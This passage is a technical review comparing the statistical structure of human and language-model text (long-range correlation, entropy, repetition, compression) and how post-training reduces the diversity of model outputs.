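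The LSTM took in only 128 characters at a time, or about two dozen words, so it had little chance to learn how a play returns to its topics. Other kinds of network failed in the same way. However, an English machine translation of *Les Misérables* kept both the correlation and the clustering of words in the French original.

Lin and Tegmark had earlier reported that an LSTM could reproduce a power law in mutual information, which measures how much knowing one character helps predict another at a given distance. Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii got the same result with the same data, which was the source code of Wikipedia pages, including formatting marks. In Shakespeare and the *Wall Street Journal*, however, mutual information almost levelled off after about ten characters, and the LSTM reproduced this too. Whether a model passes can therefore depend on the measure and the kind of text.

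Mikhaylovskiy and Churilov measured correlation with word vectors, defining C(s) as the average similarity between the vectors of words s positions apart. They first tested seven long literary and philosophical works in up to five languages. For nearly all of the works, a power law fitted C(s) better than an exponential over distances of up to 40,000 words. For the English *Moby-Dick*, the average error was about 15 per cent for the power law and at least 40 per cent for the exponential. Translations of *Don Quixote* had similar exponents in all five languages.

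They then generated one text of about 10,000 words with GPT-2 and one with S4, a model with a different design. Correlations in both texts were much stronger than in human text and hardly weakened with distance. The exponent γ was 0.027 for GPT-2 and 0.045 for S4, compared with an average of about 0.2 for English books. Between distances of 1 and 100, C(s) falls by 60 per cent with an exponent of 0.2, but by 12 per cent with an exponent of 0.027.

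Repetition could explain this, because a text that keeps repeating a phrase is as similar to itself at a distance of 5,000 words as at 50. The researchers used each model's default settings and did not test other temperatures. One text per model is too few to establish how these models usually behave. The results don't fit the argument about exponential decay very well, since the GPT-2 text followed a power law at long distances.

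The two small models in Mikhaylovskiy's later experiments on phase transitions did better. At moderate temperatures, their text showed power-law correlation up to about 2,000 words. Larger models may maintain it over longer distances.

### The largest comparison

*A Tale of Two Structures* (Alabdulmohsin and Steiner, 2025) compared more than 240,000 generated articles with the human articles they were based on. The human texts were Wikipedia articles, news stories, scientific papers, patents and US bills, with at most 1,000 of each kind. The models were Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, in both base and instruction-tuned versions, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.

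The base models continued the opening of an article. The instruction-tuned models did this too, and also wrote from six other kinds of prompt. One asked for an outline before the article. The others supplied a few keywords, many keywords, a summary, a summary with keywords, or long excerpts from the original.

The researchers dropped the first 64 tokens of each text, discarded texts with fewer than 400 tokens, and cut the rest to 400. They calculated surprisal with each of the three models and estimated H and S over distances of 8 to 320 tokens. Human text had an H of about 0.65.

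All the base models at temperature 1 tended to have slightly too high an H and S. The larger ones came closer to the human values of both exponents, whichever model calculated the surprisal. One would expect this if larger models have more accurate token probabilities, but there were only three models, from two companies, and they differed in more than size.

To isolate the effect of instruction tuning, the researchers compared base and instruction-tuned models when both had to continue a text from its opening. Instruction tuning raised H at temperatures below 1 and left S unchanged. Low temperature and instruction tuning both concentrate probability on fewer tokens, so the higher H may come from more repetitive text.

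For the instruction-tuned models as a whole, the average differences from human text were as follows, converted from logarithms to percentages:

| Kind of text | H | S | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | +2% | +21% | −44% |
| Scientific papers | +7% | +18% | −46% |
| Patents | +4% | +17% | −41% |
| US bills | −4% | +6% | −11% |
| Wikipedia | −1% | +6% | −37% |

The models' average H is close to the human value for every kind of text. Their text is far more predictable than human text, but its pattern of predictable and surprising passages is similar by this measure. The models' H values varied widely with the settings, however, while human values stayed within a narrow range.

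The prompt had the largest effect on H. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner calculated that knowing the prompt reduces the uncertainty about H by 19.7 per cent, compared with 7.2 per cent for the kind of text, 4.8 per cent for the generating model and 4.3 per cent for temperature. They grouped H into intervals of 0.1, which is coarse when average differences are only a few per cent, so the exact figures may depend on where the intervals begin. Larger models were less sensitive to the prompt.

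More information in the prompt did not always help. For S, a summary gave values further from those of human text than either a list of keywords or a set of excerpts did. Asking the model for an outline first gave better values than having it continue the opening. This fits the researchers' suggestion that people usually decide what a text is about before they write it, whereas a model continuing an opening has to infer the subject from the words so far. The suggestion does not explain why keywords worked better than a summary.

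### H and the quality of writing

Alabdulmohsin and Steiner also had Gemini 1.0 Pro rate the quality of the generated texts. Settings with a higher H had lower ratings, and H predicted the ratings much better than S or average surprisal. Average surprisal is a poor guide to quality because a worthless text that repeats one word has very low surprisal. Such a text would have a very high H.

A lower H is not always better. Random text would have an H near 0.5, below the human value, and would also be worthless. The relation is negative because model text rarely has an H below the human value. Loops at temperature 0 may account for much of the relation, and simpler counts can detect those.

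The ratings also all come from Gemini 1.0 Pro, which wrote the keywords and summaries for the prompts, generated some of the articles and calculated some of the surprisals. Ratings from people, or from an unrelated model, would show whether H tracks quality in general or only Gemini's ratings of it.

The meaning of S is less clear, because a low S can occur without any of the structure that makes a text coherent. The researchers treat a low S as a sign of rich detail at every scale. But after τ independent steps, a running total is typically about √τ away from its starting point, so the chance that it has hardly moved falls as 1/√τ and S is 0.5, lower than the 0.59 that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measured for human text. Their lowest S, 0.42, came from the mathematics questions, which had no long-range dependence.

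### What 400 tokens can show

Four hundred tokens are about 300 words, less than a page of a book. A passage this short usually stays on one topic, so it can't show whether a model moves between topics and returns to them as a human writer does. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner acknowledge that their estimates are less accurate than the earlier ones from 2,000 tokens. They treated human and generated texts the same way, so the comparison is fair, but it covers only medium-range structure.

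Each value of H also describes a collection of texts from one combination of model, prompt, temperature and subject. The exponents are properties of the process that produces the texts, and a single short text gives too little data to estimate them, so we can't use these results to tell whether a model wrote a particular article. The collections leave out short answers, which are a large part of what assistants write.

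### Correlation dimension

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, propose a measure based on a model's next-token probabilities. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The logarithms of these probabilities are the coordinates of a point, so the text becomes a path through a space with tens of thousands of dimensions.

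Two points are close if the model expects nearly the same continuations at both positions. In principle, one could then cut the text between them without much effect on what follows. Let P(ε) be the share of all pairs of points that are less than ε apart. For small ε,

P(ε) ∝ ε^d

and d is the correlation dimension. If the points were spread evenly along a line, halving ε would halve P(ε), and d would be 1. On a flat surface, P(ε) would fall to a quarter, and d would be 2. Repetitive text keeps returning to the same few points, which gives a low d.

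They measured articles from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* with models including GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon3, OpenLLaMA, Yi1.5 and Mamba. As the models' predictions improved, d settled near 6.5. At that value, halving ε leaves about one in ninety of the close pairs. Shuffled text usually had a d above 10, computer code about 5, and explicitly repetitive text 1.8.

The correlation dimension, d, partly reflects long contexts. When a model could see only the last token, d was about 3. It rose to about 8 with 32 tokens of context and fell to about 6.5 with more. But the formula ignores how far apart two positions are in the text, so the correlation dimension, unlike C(s) and H, can't show how dependence weakens with distance.

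Most of these results also describe how models process human text, not the text that models generate. One of the experiments on generated text used Falcon3-10B to measure both ordinary answers to twenty questions and answers deliberately made worse with GPT-4o.

| Answers | Correlation dimension | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.04 | 10.79 |
| Bland | 4.51 | 4.24 |
| Incoherent | 3.96 | 13.24 |
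| Repetitive | 3.80 | 1.25 |

All three kinds of bad answer had a lower d than the ordinary ones, whereas perplexity was higher for incoherent answers and lower for the other two kinds. But no single value of d identifies good text. The ordinary answers were well below the 6.5 of the encyclopedia articles, and incoherence lowered d here, although shuffling raises it.

In another test, eight models continued a list of random English names. Weaker models tended to become repetitive, which lowered d. Values of d ranged from 3.54 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct to 8.89 for Yi1.5-34B and InternLM2.5-20B. Ranking the models by d gave nearly the same order as HelloEval, a benchmark of long text generation, with a rank correlation of 0.95. A list of names has no topics or narrative, so this test can detect repetition but not whether a model organises a long text as a person would.

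Du and Tanaka-Ishii note that the measure needs a model's full token probabilities, which companies usually don't provide for closed models such as GPT-4. But researchers can measure a closed model's text using an open model's probabilities, as was done for GPT-4o's answers with Falcon3-10B. They could do the same with long texts from the newest assistants. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) compares such texts with human texts by their repeated sequences.

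## Do long texts from models reuse their material as human texts do?

Long stories from GPT-3.5 Turbo seem to reuse their wording more than human books of the same length, and stories from GPT-5 seem to reuse it less. Both findings come from one study, in which each model wrote all its stories from the same prompt. Tests on other texts, using compression or estimates of entropy, have given conflicting results on whether people or models write more repetitively.

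Most of these tests measure exact repetition. A text could have a human-like Hurst exponent and still repeat whole phrases far more or far less often than people do.

### Block entropy

A block is a run of m consecutive characters. Block entropy measures how uncertain one is about which block will turn up at a random place in a text. If block w has probability p(w), the entropy in bits is

H(m) = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

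Eight equally likely blocks give an entropy of 3 bits. If the characters of a text were in random order, H(m) would rise by the same amount with each extra character. In real text, earlier characters help to predict the next one, so H(m) rises more slowly as blocks get longer. An "e" after "becaus" adds almost nothing. The entropy rate is the amount that each further character adds in the long run.

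Claude Shannon estimated this amount by having people guess the next character of a text. He thought it levelled off once they had seen about 100 characters. In 1990, Wolfgang Hilberg argued that Shannon's data were equally consistent with the amount continuing to fall in proportion to 1/√m. Block entropy would then grow as √m, and the entropy rate would be zero.

In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) repeated the guessing game with four language models in place of people. On web pages, the models' predictions kept improving slowly with more preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters. The improvement showed no sign of levelling off there, though it seemed to on poems. So in at least some kinds of human text, a passage still depends on what the writer wrote several pages earlier.

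### Counting repetitions

Most long blocks of characters occur only once in a text, so their probabilities are hard to estimate. In *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, Tanaka-Ishii instead studies the blocks that recur. The word "banana" has five blocks of length two: ba, an, na, an, na. Three are distinct, so two are repetitions. In *The Hermit of Far End*, a novel of 586,533 characters, some blocks of nearly 60 characters recur. Shuffling the characters makes repetitions disappear at much shorter lengths.

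To turn such counts into an entropy, she uses the Rényi entropy of order q:

H_q(m) = log₂ (Σ p(w)^q) / (1 − q)

In "banana", the three distinct blocks have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Their squares add up to 0.36, so the entropy of order 2 is −log₂ 0.36, or 1.47 bits. The sum of squares is also the chance that two blocks drawn at random are the same, so order 2 suits a study of repetition. Higher orders give more weight to the most common blocks. She used orders 2, 3 and 4, and left out blocks that occurred fewer than q times.

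Text length limits the measurement, because a text of 600,000 characters can't contain more than 600,000 distinct blocks of any length, however many its author could have written. Tanaka-Ishii therefore estimates S(m), the effective number of possible blocks. For order 2, if the text has T(m) blocks in total,

H₂(m) ≈ log₂ S(m) − log₂ (1 + S(m)/T(m))

She gets the ratio of S(m) to T(m) from the proportion of blocks that are repetitions.

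She then fits two forms of growth to the result. In the first, log₂ S(m) is proportional to m^b, where m is the block length and b is the power exponent. In the second, it is proportional to (log₂ m)^g, where g is the log-power exponent. With b = 0.5 and g = 1, both forms double as the block length increases from 4 to 16 characters. From 16 to 64 characters, the first doubles again, but the second grows by only 50%.

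Tanaka-Ishii interprets the first form as a sign that a text keeps producing new combinations, and the second as a sign that it mostly recombines what it already contains. The data don't clearly favour either form. At order 2, the log-power form fitted better for 33 of the 100 shortest human texts and 66 of the 100 longest. With either form, a higher exponent means entropy grows faster with block length. Characters in random order would have a power exponent of 1.

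### Stories from four GPT models

Tanaka-Ishii generated 100 stories with each of four OpenAI models. For each set, she drew 100 human texts of about the same lengths from Project Gutenberg. These are the average exponents at order 2:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Power exponent: model | Power exponent: human | Log-power exponent: model | Log-power exponent: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
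| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35,000 | 0.347 | 0.414 | 0.773 | 0.804 |
| GPT-4o mini | 111,000 | 0.424 | 0.406 | 0.894 | 0.848 |
| GPT-5 mini | 347,000 | 0.505 | 0.396 | 1.031 | 0.892 |
| GPT-5 | 601,000 | 0.485 | 0.371 | 1.043 | 0.882 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo is below the human values and the two GPT-5 models are well above them. GPT-4o mini's power exponent is closest to the human values, probably because it falls between those of the other models and not because the model writes most like a novelist. Massaro's two memoirs are consistent with the low value for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Only 76 per cent of the four-word sequences in the early ChatGPT memoir were distinct, compared with 99 per cent in *The Education of Henry Adams*.

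Tanaka-Ishii describes the increase across models as steady and links it to model size. But the power exponent at order 2 is highest for GPT-5 mini. OpenAI has also not published the sizes of these models, which differ in age and training as well.

The human averages are only approximately stable across text lengths, although she describes them as stable and the two longest groups of human texts did not differ significantly. At order 4, the human log-power exponent rises from 0.669 in the shortest group to 0.818 in the longest. This increase of 0.149 is larger than the gap of 0.126 between GPT-5 and its matched books at the same order, so a comparison with human texts of a different length could easily have misled her.

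The power exponent varies about twice as much among the longest human texts (standard deviation 0.108) as among GPT-5's stories (0.051). GPT-5's average is only about one human standard deviation above the human average. If the human values follow a bell curve, about one human book in seven has an exponent above GPT-5's average, so the exponent separates collections much better than single books.

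### One prompt, twenty parts

Each prompt told the model that it was a genius storyteller and asked it to tell a story of more than 200,000 tokens in 20 parts, one part at a time. No model's stories came close to that length on average, except perhaps GPT-5's. Assuming four or five characters per token, GPT-5's stories reached roughly 60 to 75 per cent of the target, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's reached about 4 per cent. If the models wrote all 20 parts, a part averaged about 1,750 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 30,000 for GPT-5.

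Writing a long text in parts could increase or decrease reuse. A model might repeat more if it begins every part with a summary or ends it with the same kind of cliffhanger. If it instead fills each part with new scenes and images, it might repeat less than a novelist who returns to the same places and conflicts. Tanaka-Ishii doesn't report the sampling temperature or whether the model could see all the earlier parts when it wrote the next one.

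The single prompt also makes the smaller variation among the models' stories hard to interpret. A hundred answers to one request would probably resemble each other more than a hundred books by many authors, even if people wrote the answers. The human texts match the stories in length, but she doesn't describe matching them in genre or period.

Newer models also wrote longer stories, so the trend across models could partly be an effect of length. In human texts, the power exponent falls slightly with length, which is the opposite of the trend across models, but models may respond to length differently. *POLARIS* (2026), a study of story writing by small models, reports a self-repetition score of 0.107 for LongWriter-Zero-32B on one benchmark and 0.694 on longer stories averaging 11,500 words, though the prompts also differed. If GPT-5 also repeated itself more in longer stories, length would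 be an unlikely cause of its high exponents.

Tanaka-Ishii partly checked this with 30 essays generated by each model. GPT-4o mini's essays were shorter than GPT-3.5 Turbo's (28,000 characters versus 36,000), and she found broadly the same trend across models as in the stories. She found that the exponents in scientific writing were lower overall but also rose with newer models. She had no human essays or scientific texts long enough for comparison.

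The range of block lengths in the fit could also affect the exponents, since longer texts contain longer repeats. As human texts get longer, their power exponent falls and their log-power exponent rises, as expected if the true curve lies between the two forms. Both exponents are higher for GPT-5 than for the matched books, so a different range of block lengths can't fully explain the difference.

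An exponent also doesn't give the level of entropy. If two texts had the same entropy for blocks of 30 characters, the one with the higher power exponent would have lower entropy, and so more repetition, in shorter blocks. If they had the same entropy for short blocks, the text with the higher exponent would have less repetition in long ones. The second case seems more likely here, because very short blocks mostly reflect spelling, which people and models share. Counts of the repetitions in both sets of texts would show which case applies, but she doesn't give them.

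Tanaka-Ishii suggests that the models reuse earlier material less than people do and rely more on structure they generate locally, possibly because they learn to predict the next token and make limited use of their context. This doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo, which also learned to predict the next token, falls on the other side of the human average. Later training may have discouraged repetition so strongly that the newer models repeat material less than novelists do. The newer ChatGPT models that Kendro and colleagues tested also repeated words less at short distances. Neither study tested the effect of training directly.

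### The longest repeated sequence

Earlier research looked only at the longest sequence that occurs more than once. In "banana" this is "ana", whose two occurrences overlap. Its length grows with text length n approximately as

(log₂ n)^η

where η is 1 for independent characters. *Maximal Repetition and Zero Entropy Rate* (2016) reports this kind of growth for 35 texts in English, French and German, with the longest repeat growing faster than in shuffled text.

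By this measure, GPT-5's text is much closer to human text than GPT-3.5 Turbo's is. Tanaka-Ishii found an average η of 2.09 for GPT-5 and 2.45 for the matched books, compared with 3.82 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 2.86 for its matched books. She considers GPT-5's text similar to human text, apart from its smaller variation. But judging by her averages and standard deviations, the gap between GPT-5 and the matched books is about two and a half standard errors, so it may not be due to chance. GPT-5's lower η also means less repetition, which agrees with the other exponents.

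The longest repeat is a fragile measure because a single refrain or quoted letter can determine it. Estimates of η failed for seven of the 100 longest human texts. In the complete works of Shakespeare, some sequences of about 350 characters recur, but the entropy grows very slowly once blocks exceed about 50 characters, so the few very long repeats are a poor guide to how the rest of the text reuses its material.

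### Compression

A simpler way to measure reuse is to compress the text. The common program gzip replaces a repeated string with a reference to an earlier occurrence if that occurrence is within about 32,000 characters. The ratio of compressed size to original size is therefore lower for more repetitive text.

Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, compared these ratios in three settings. In the first, they compared human continuations of human texts with continuations by GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and four Llama models. To control for length, they used 1,000 human and 1,000 model continuations, all 466 to 489 words long. The models' text was more compressible, although its word frequencies had about the same entropy as those of human text. The difference must therefore come largely from how the words were arranged or spelled. After about 20 sentences, the models'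 ratio kept falling while the human ratio stayed level.

The second comparison covered 9,279 Wikipedia pages and their counterparts in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that the model Grok writes, partly by rewriting Wikipedia. The Grokipedia pages became clearly more compressible than the Wikipedia pages at around 50 sentences, but the gap narrowed towards 500. Hadad and colleagues think the gap narrowed partly because Grok mostly rewrites the beginning of a page. Grokipedia's words were more varied even though its text was more compressible.

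The third comparison found little difference between human and model text. It used 20,000 posts from Reddit and 20,000 from Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write the posts. The agents' posts were slightly less compressible than the human ones, and the gap narrowed after about 25 sentences. The researchers suggest that short posts contain too little text for regularities to build up, and that the agents' prompts may encourage a more casual style.

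A classifier that combined compression with measures such as vocabulary size and the distance between repeated words was right 93 per cent of the time on the continuations, 85 per cent on the encyclopedias and 88 per cent on the posts. The 93 per cent is less impressive if the test set had six model texts for every human one, as the corpus does, because a program that always answered "model" would then be right 86 per cent of the time. The result on the posts shows that other features can separate model texts from human ones even when compression barely does.

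Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, found the opposite on 200 samples from another collection. The human text was more compressible, with a ratio of 0.541 compared with 0.587 for model text. They don't report matching the samples by length, which matters because gzip finds fewer repeats in a shorter text. Still, greater compressibility can't be a general property of model text.

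These results don't contradict the finding that GPT-5 reuses less material in long stories. A continuation of 480 words is less than a hundredth as long as an average GPT-5 story, and the compression tests used different models.

### Entropy rates

*Entropy in Large Language Models* (Scharringhausen, 2026) estimated entropy rates for 18 models, mostly open ones from Mistral and other developers. The models wrote about 100 million words of essays on countries, capitals, animals, apple varieties and physical constants. The paper compared these essays with a public collection of American English.

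| Source | Estimated entropy rate |
|---|---|
| Human, spoken | 1.255 |
| Human, written | 0.716 |
| All models, temperatures up to 1 | 0.618 |
| Mistral's service, single temperatures up to 1 | 0.433 to 0.475 |
| The other service, single temperatures up to 1 | 0.530 to 0.587 |

The models' texts have lower estimated entropy rates than human texts, but the method is too weak to support much of a conclusion. Scharringhausen estimated the rate by measuring how predictable the next item is after up to six earlier ones, then extrapolating to infinitely many. Most long contexts are rare even in millions of words, and an item that follows a context seen only once looks perfectly predictable. At a temperature of 1.5, the estimates were negative, which is impossible for an entropy rate.

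His unit, bits per word, is also doubtful, because *Regular Hilberg Processes* (2015) puts the usual estimate for natural language at about 1 bit per character, which would be several bits per word. Hundreds of essays from the same template are bound to share phrases, whereas the human collection covers many genres. The gap between human speech and human writing is more than five times the gap between human writing and all the models together.

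A better test uses the model's own probabilities. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared two quantities that should be equal if a model has learned the distribution of human text: its average uncertainty about each token as it writes, and its average loss on human text. They tested base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages, stories and code of up to 1,024 tokens.

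The models' loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but their uncertainty about their own text rose. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already found the same rise in an LSTM and GPT-2. On Wikipedia passages and stories, uncertainty rose almost as fast in the largest models as in the smallest. So long texts from base models tend to become less predictable as they go on at temperature 1, but fall into loops at a low temperature.

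Cao and colleagues connect the slow improvement to Zipf's law. In a simplified model, the text goes off course whenever the model produces a token that it saw only once in training. With N training tokens and a Zipf exponent α above 1, the probability of this is proportional to

N^(1/α − 1)

For α = 1.5, which they measured for code, a thousand times more data makes such a token ten times less likely. For α = 1.1, close to their value for stories, the same reduction takes about a hundred billion times more data. This is an analogy for the behaviour of real models, which don't choose tokens independently. But the drift did shrink faster with model size for code than for stories.

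Instruction tuning lowers the uncertainty, and in the largest models the uncertainty falls below the loss on human text. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures the same kind of change with a branching factor, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens available at each step. Post-training typically cut this number by a factor of two to five, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

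The entropy rate of human text isn't perfectly constant either. *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (2023) used GPT-2 to measure it in news articles and found that it sometimes fell and sometimes fluctuated as the articles went on. A low entropy rate also doesn't show that a model is reusing earlier passages, because a conventional sentence can be highly predictable the first time it appears.

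## What diversity does post-training remove, and do the laws register it?

Post-training makes a model's answers to the same prompt much more alike in meaning, and it can also make their grammar less varied. But their words often become more varied, at least in stories and other open-ended writing. The statistical laws describe how often and where words occur, so a model can lose most of its variety of meaning and still fit them equally well.

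### A thousand copies of one essay

*Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of diversity: lexical (variety of words and short word sequences), syntactic (variety of sentence structures) and semantic (variety of meanings). "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" have the same words and structure but different meanings. "The doctor came late" and "The physician was not on time" mean much the same in different words. Across the models and tasks tested, lexical diversity had almost no correlation with syntactic diversity (0.13) or semantic diversity (−0.14), but syntactic and semantic diversity had a correlation of 0.55.

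Any of the three can vary within a text or across texts. Diversity across texts also depends on the prompts, because a model that always gives the same answer to the same question may still give very different answers to different questions.

The statistical laws mostly describe single texts, or the pooled word counts of many. Suppose a collection consists of a thousand copies of one human essay. Each copy has the same Zipf curve, vocabulary growth, clustering and long-range correlation as the original, so it passes every test that the original passes. Pooling the copies multiplies every word count by 1,000, which leaves the ranks and the slope of the Zipf curve unchanged.

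The pooled vocabulary curve does reveal the copying. It reaches 420 distinct words at the end of the first copy and stays there for the other 999,000 running words. A thousand different essays with a Heaps exponent of 0.6 would have about 26,500. (The copies would also all have the same vocabulary size, which the other form of Taylor's law would show.)

Paraphrases could hide even this. If someone rewrote the essay a thousand times with different synonyms, the pooled vocabulary would keep growing for a long time, although the argument never changed. Post-trained models seem to do something similar.

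### Where Olmo 3 loses variety of meaning

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured diversity at each stage in the training of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, after every stage. The researchers tested 13 checkpoints, each with seven billion parameters. These were the base model, three checkpoints from the Think line, which reasons step by step before it answers, and three from the Instruct line, which answers directly. The other six were RL-Zero models, trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

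Each checkpoint wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, most of which had 500 prompts. The tasks included summaries, code, maths problems, stories and questions about values. For the Think models, the researchers removed the reasoning and measured only the final answers.

To measure semantic diversity, they used a separate network to convert each answer into a vector that reflects its meaning. They then averaged the distance between the vectors over all pairs of the 16 answers. A score of 0 means that all the answers have the same meaning, and a score near 1 means that they have little to do with each other. This table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score:

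| Line | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct end with about the same diversity but lose it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues connect this difference to the training data. Think learned from about 2.3 million examples from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's examples came from more sources. After fine-tuning, Think had little diversity left for preference training to remove.

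The two lines in the table overlap, because Instruct's developers started from the Think checkpoint, which had already lost 62 per cent, rather than from the base model, and fine-tuned it again. Instruct's figure of −38 therefore combines a loss of 62 points with a recovery of 24, which suggests that later fine-tuning can restore some diversity. But the second set of examples also left out the reasoning and added calls to software tools, so the comparison can't show that the number of sources made the difference.

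RL-Zero's 93 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because most of these models improved very little, and a model naturally keeps most of its variety if training barely changes it. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model answered 56 per cent of problems correctly on its first attempt. The RL-Zero models scored between 50 and 61 per cent, Instruct 80 and Think 93.

The researchers also tested whether reasoning before answering makes the answers less diverse, by having the Think models answer without reasoning. On most tasks, accuracy fell but semantic diversity hardly changed. They concluded that the loss of diversity is in the models' weights and that changing the answer format can't undo it.

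Their own scores show an exception for summaries. When Think summarised Reddit posts without reasoning first, its diversity score doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, but quality fell sharply. GPT-4.1 mini, used as the judge, rated Think's summaries better than the reference summaries 38 per cent of the time with reasoning and 12.5 per cent without. Much of the extra variety may therefore have come from bad summaries.

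### More varied words, more similar stories

Lexical and semantic diversity moved furthest apart in story writing:

| Model | Lexical diversity | Semantic diversity | Effective number of different stories out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.23 | 0.54 | 6.9 |
| Think | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.6 |
| Instruct | 0.79 | 0.20 | 2.6 |
| RL-Zero | 0.29 to 0.40 | 0.52 to 0.55 | 6.7 to 7.0 |

The last column is the Vendi Score, which would be 1 for 16 identical stories and 16 for stories with nothing in common. It uses the same vectors as the semantic score, so it is not independent evidence. The judge preferred the finished Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's about 97 per cent of the time, so the stories improved as they became more alike.

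The way the lexical score works explains part of the contrast. For each length n from one to five, the researchers pooled the 16 answers and counted the distinct sequences of that length, U. They divided this by the number one would expect if all T sequences were random draws from a vocabulary of size V:

EAD(n) = U / (V (1 − (1 − 1/V)^T))

The lexical score is the average over the five lengths. When T is much smaller than V, the denominator is close to T, so the score is roughly the proportion of sequences that are distinct. It falls if a story repeats itself or if the stories repeat each other.

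Suppose we pool 16 stories of 1,000 sequences each, and the lexical score is the share of sequences in the pool that are distinct. If a base model often gets stuck in loops, each story may have only 230 distinct sequences, and the score will be about 0.23 even if no two stories share any. An assistant that avoids loops may have 900 distinct sequences in each story. Even if overlap between its stories reduces the pooled total from 14,400 distinct sequences to 12,800, the score is still about 0.80. So the lexical score can rise because within-text diversity increases, even as across-text diversity falls.

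Loops are a likely cause because Karouzos and colleagues sampled all the models at a low temperature, 0.6, with nucleus sampling at 0.95. They also ran the base model at its recommended settings, a temperature of 1 and nucleus sampling at 0.7. Its lexical score for stories rose from 0.23 to 0.36, about a fifth of the way to Think's score.

This check doesn't isolate the effect of temperature, because the nucleus setting changed too. The new nucleus setting excluded more of the unlikely tokens, so ordinary sampling at temperature 1 might close more of the gap. But the sampling settings can't explain the loss of semantic diversity. The base model's semantic score was also higher at the recommended settings (0.59 instead of 0.54), which makes the fall to 0.20 slightly larger.

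In both Think and Instruct, lexical diversity ended above the base model's level on ten tasks and below it on five: two sets of maths problems, two of programming problems and one of summaries.

Guo and colleagues found a similar split between words and meaning with a different design. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models with roughly seven billion parameters each. Each model continued 10,000 story openings, once each, so the results describe variety across prompts. To measure syntactic diversity, they used a program to parse each sentence into a tree showing which words depend on which others, then averaged the differences between trees.

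After instruction tuning, lexical diversity rose, semantic diversity fell, and syntactic diversity fell further. These models also generated text at a temperature of 0.6, so repetitive loops may again have lowered the base versions' lexical scores.

Guo and colleagues measured each stage separately for one model, an earlier Olmo. Fine-tuning on examples barely changed any of the three scores, while preference training raised lexical diversity and lowered syntactic diversity. This seems to conflict with the result for Olmo 3 Think, which lost most of its semantic diversity in fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues think the difference depends on how broad the fine-tuning data is. The choice of prompts could also matter. If fine-tuning makes a model's 16 answers to one prompt alike, a test with one answer per prompt may miss it.

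The models' stories were less varied than human stories in words, grammar and meaning. Guo and colleagues also compared the sentence structures in the two sets of stories. More than 99 per cent of the models' structures were similar to ones that people used, but the models' stories covered only 35 per cent (Llama) to 75 per cent (Qwen) of the human structures. Individual sentences therefore look normal, and the missing structures only become apparent in a large collection.

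Asking the models to be as creative as possible made little difference to any of the scores. Raising the temperature increased lexical diversity but had no consistent effect on semantic diversity. A higher temperature also improves instruction-tuned models' fit to Zipf's law, so a setting that brings word statistics closer to those of human text may leave the stories as similar in meaning as before.

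Neither study fitted any of the statistical laws. Their lexical scores come closest to Heaps' law, since both depend on the number of distinct items in a collection. By these scores alone, post-training would seem to make stories more diverse.

### Narrower or only more accurate?

Some of the lost diversity was not worth keeping. For example, a base model that gives ten different wrong answers to a sum has more diverse output than a model that is always right. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measured semantic diversity among only the correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. Its last column, calculated from the other four, shows the share of the diversity loss that remains when only correct answers are counted.

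| Task | Base, all answers | Base, correct only | Instruct, all answers | Instruct, correct only | Share of the loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| Algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| Geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |
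| Programming (MBPP) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |

Removing wrong answers accounts for about a third of the diversity loss in maths, most of the loss on HumanEval and very little of it on IFEval. The researchers' figures differ somewhat, perhaps because they averaged in another way. They attribute 57 to 64 per cent of the loss in maths and 83 per cent on IFEval to genuine narrowing. For MBPP they attribute 38 per cent to narrowing, but their average scores give 62 per cent for Instruct and 65 per cent for Think, so they may have swapped the share due to narrowing with the share due to removing wrong answers.

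The HumanEval figure is the least certain because the researchers could score only problems with at least two correct answers among the 16, and the base model solved few. Its correct programs probably come from the easiest problems, which have fewer ways to write a solution.

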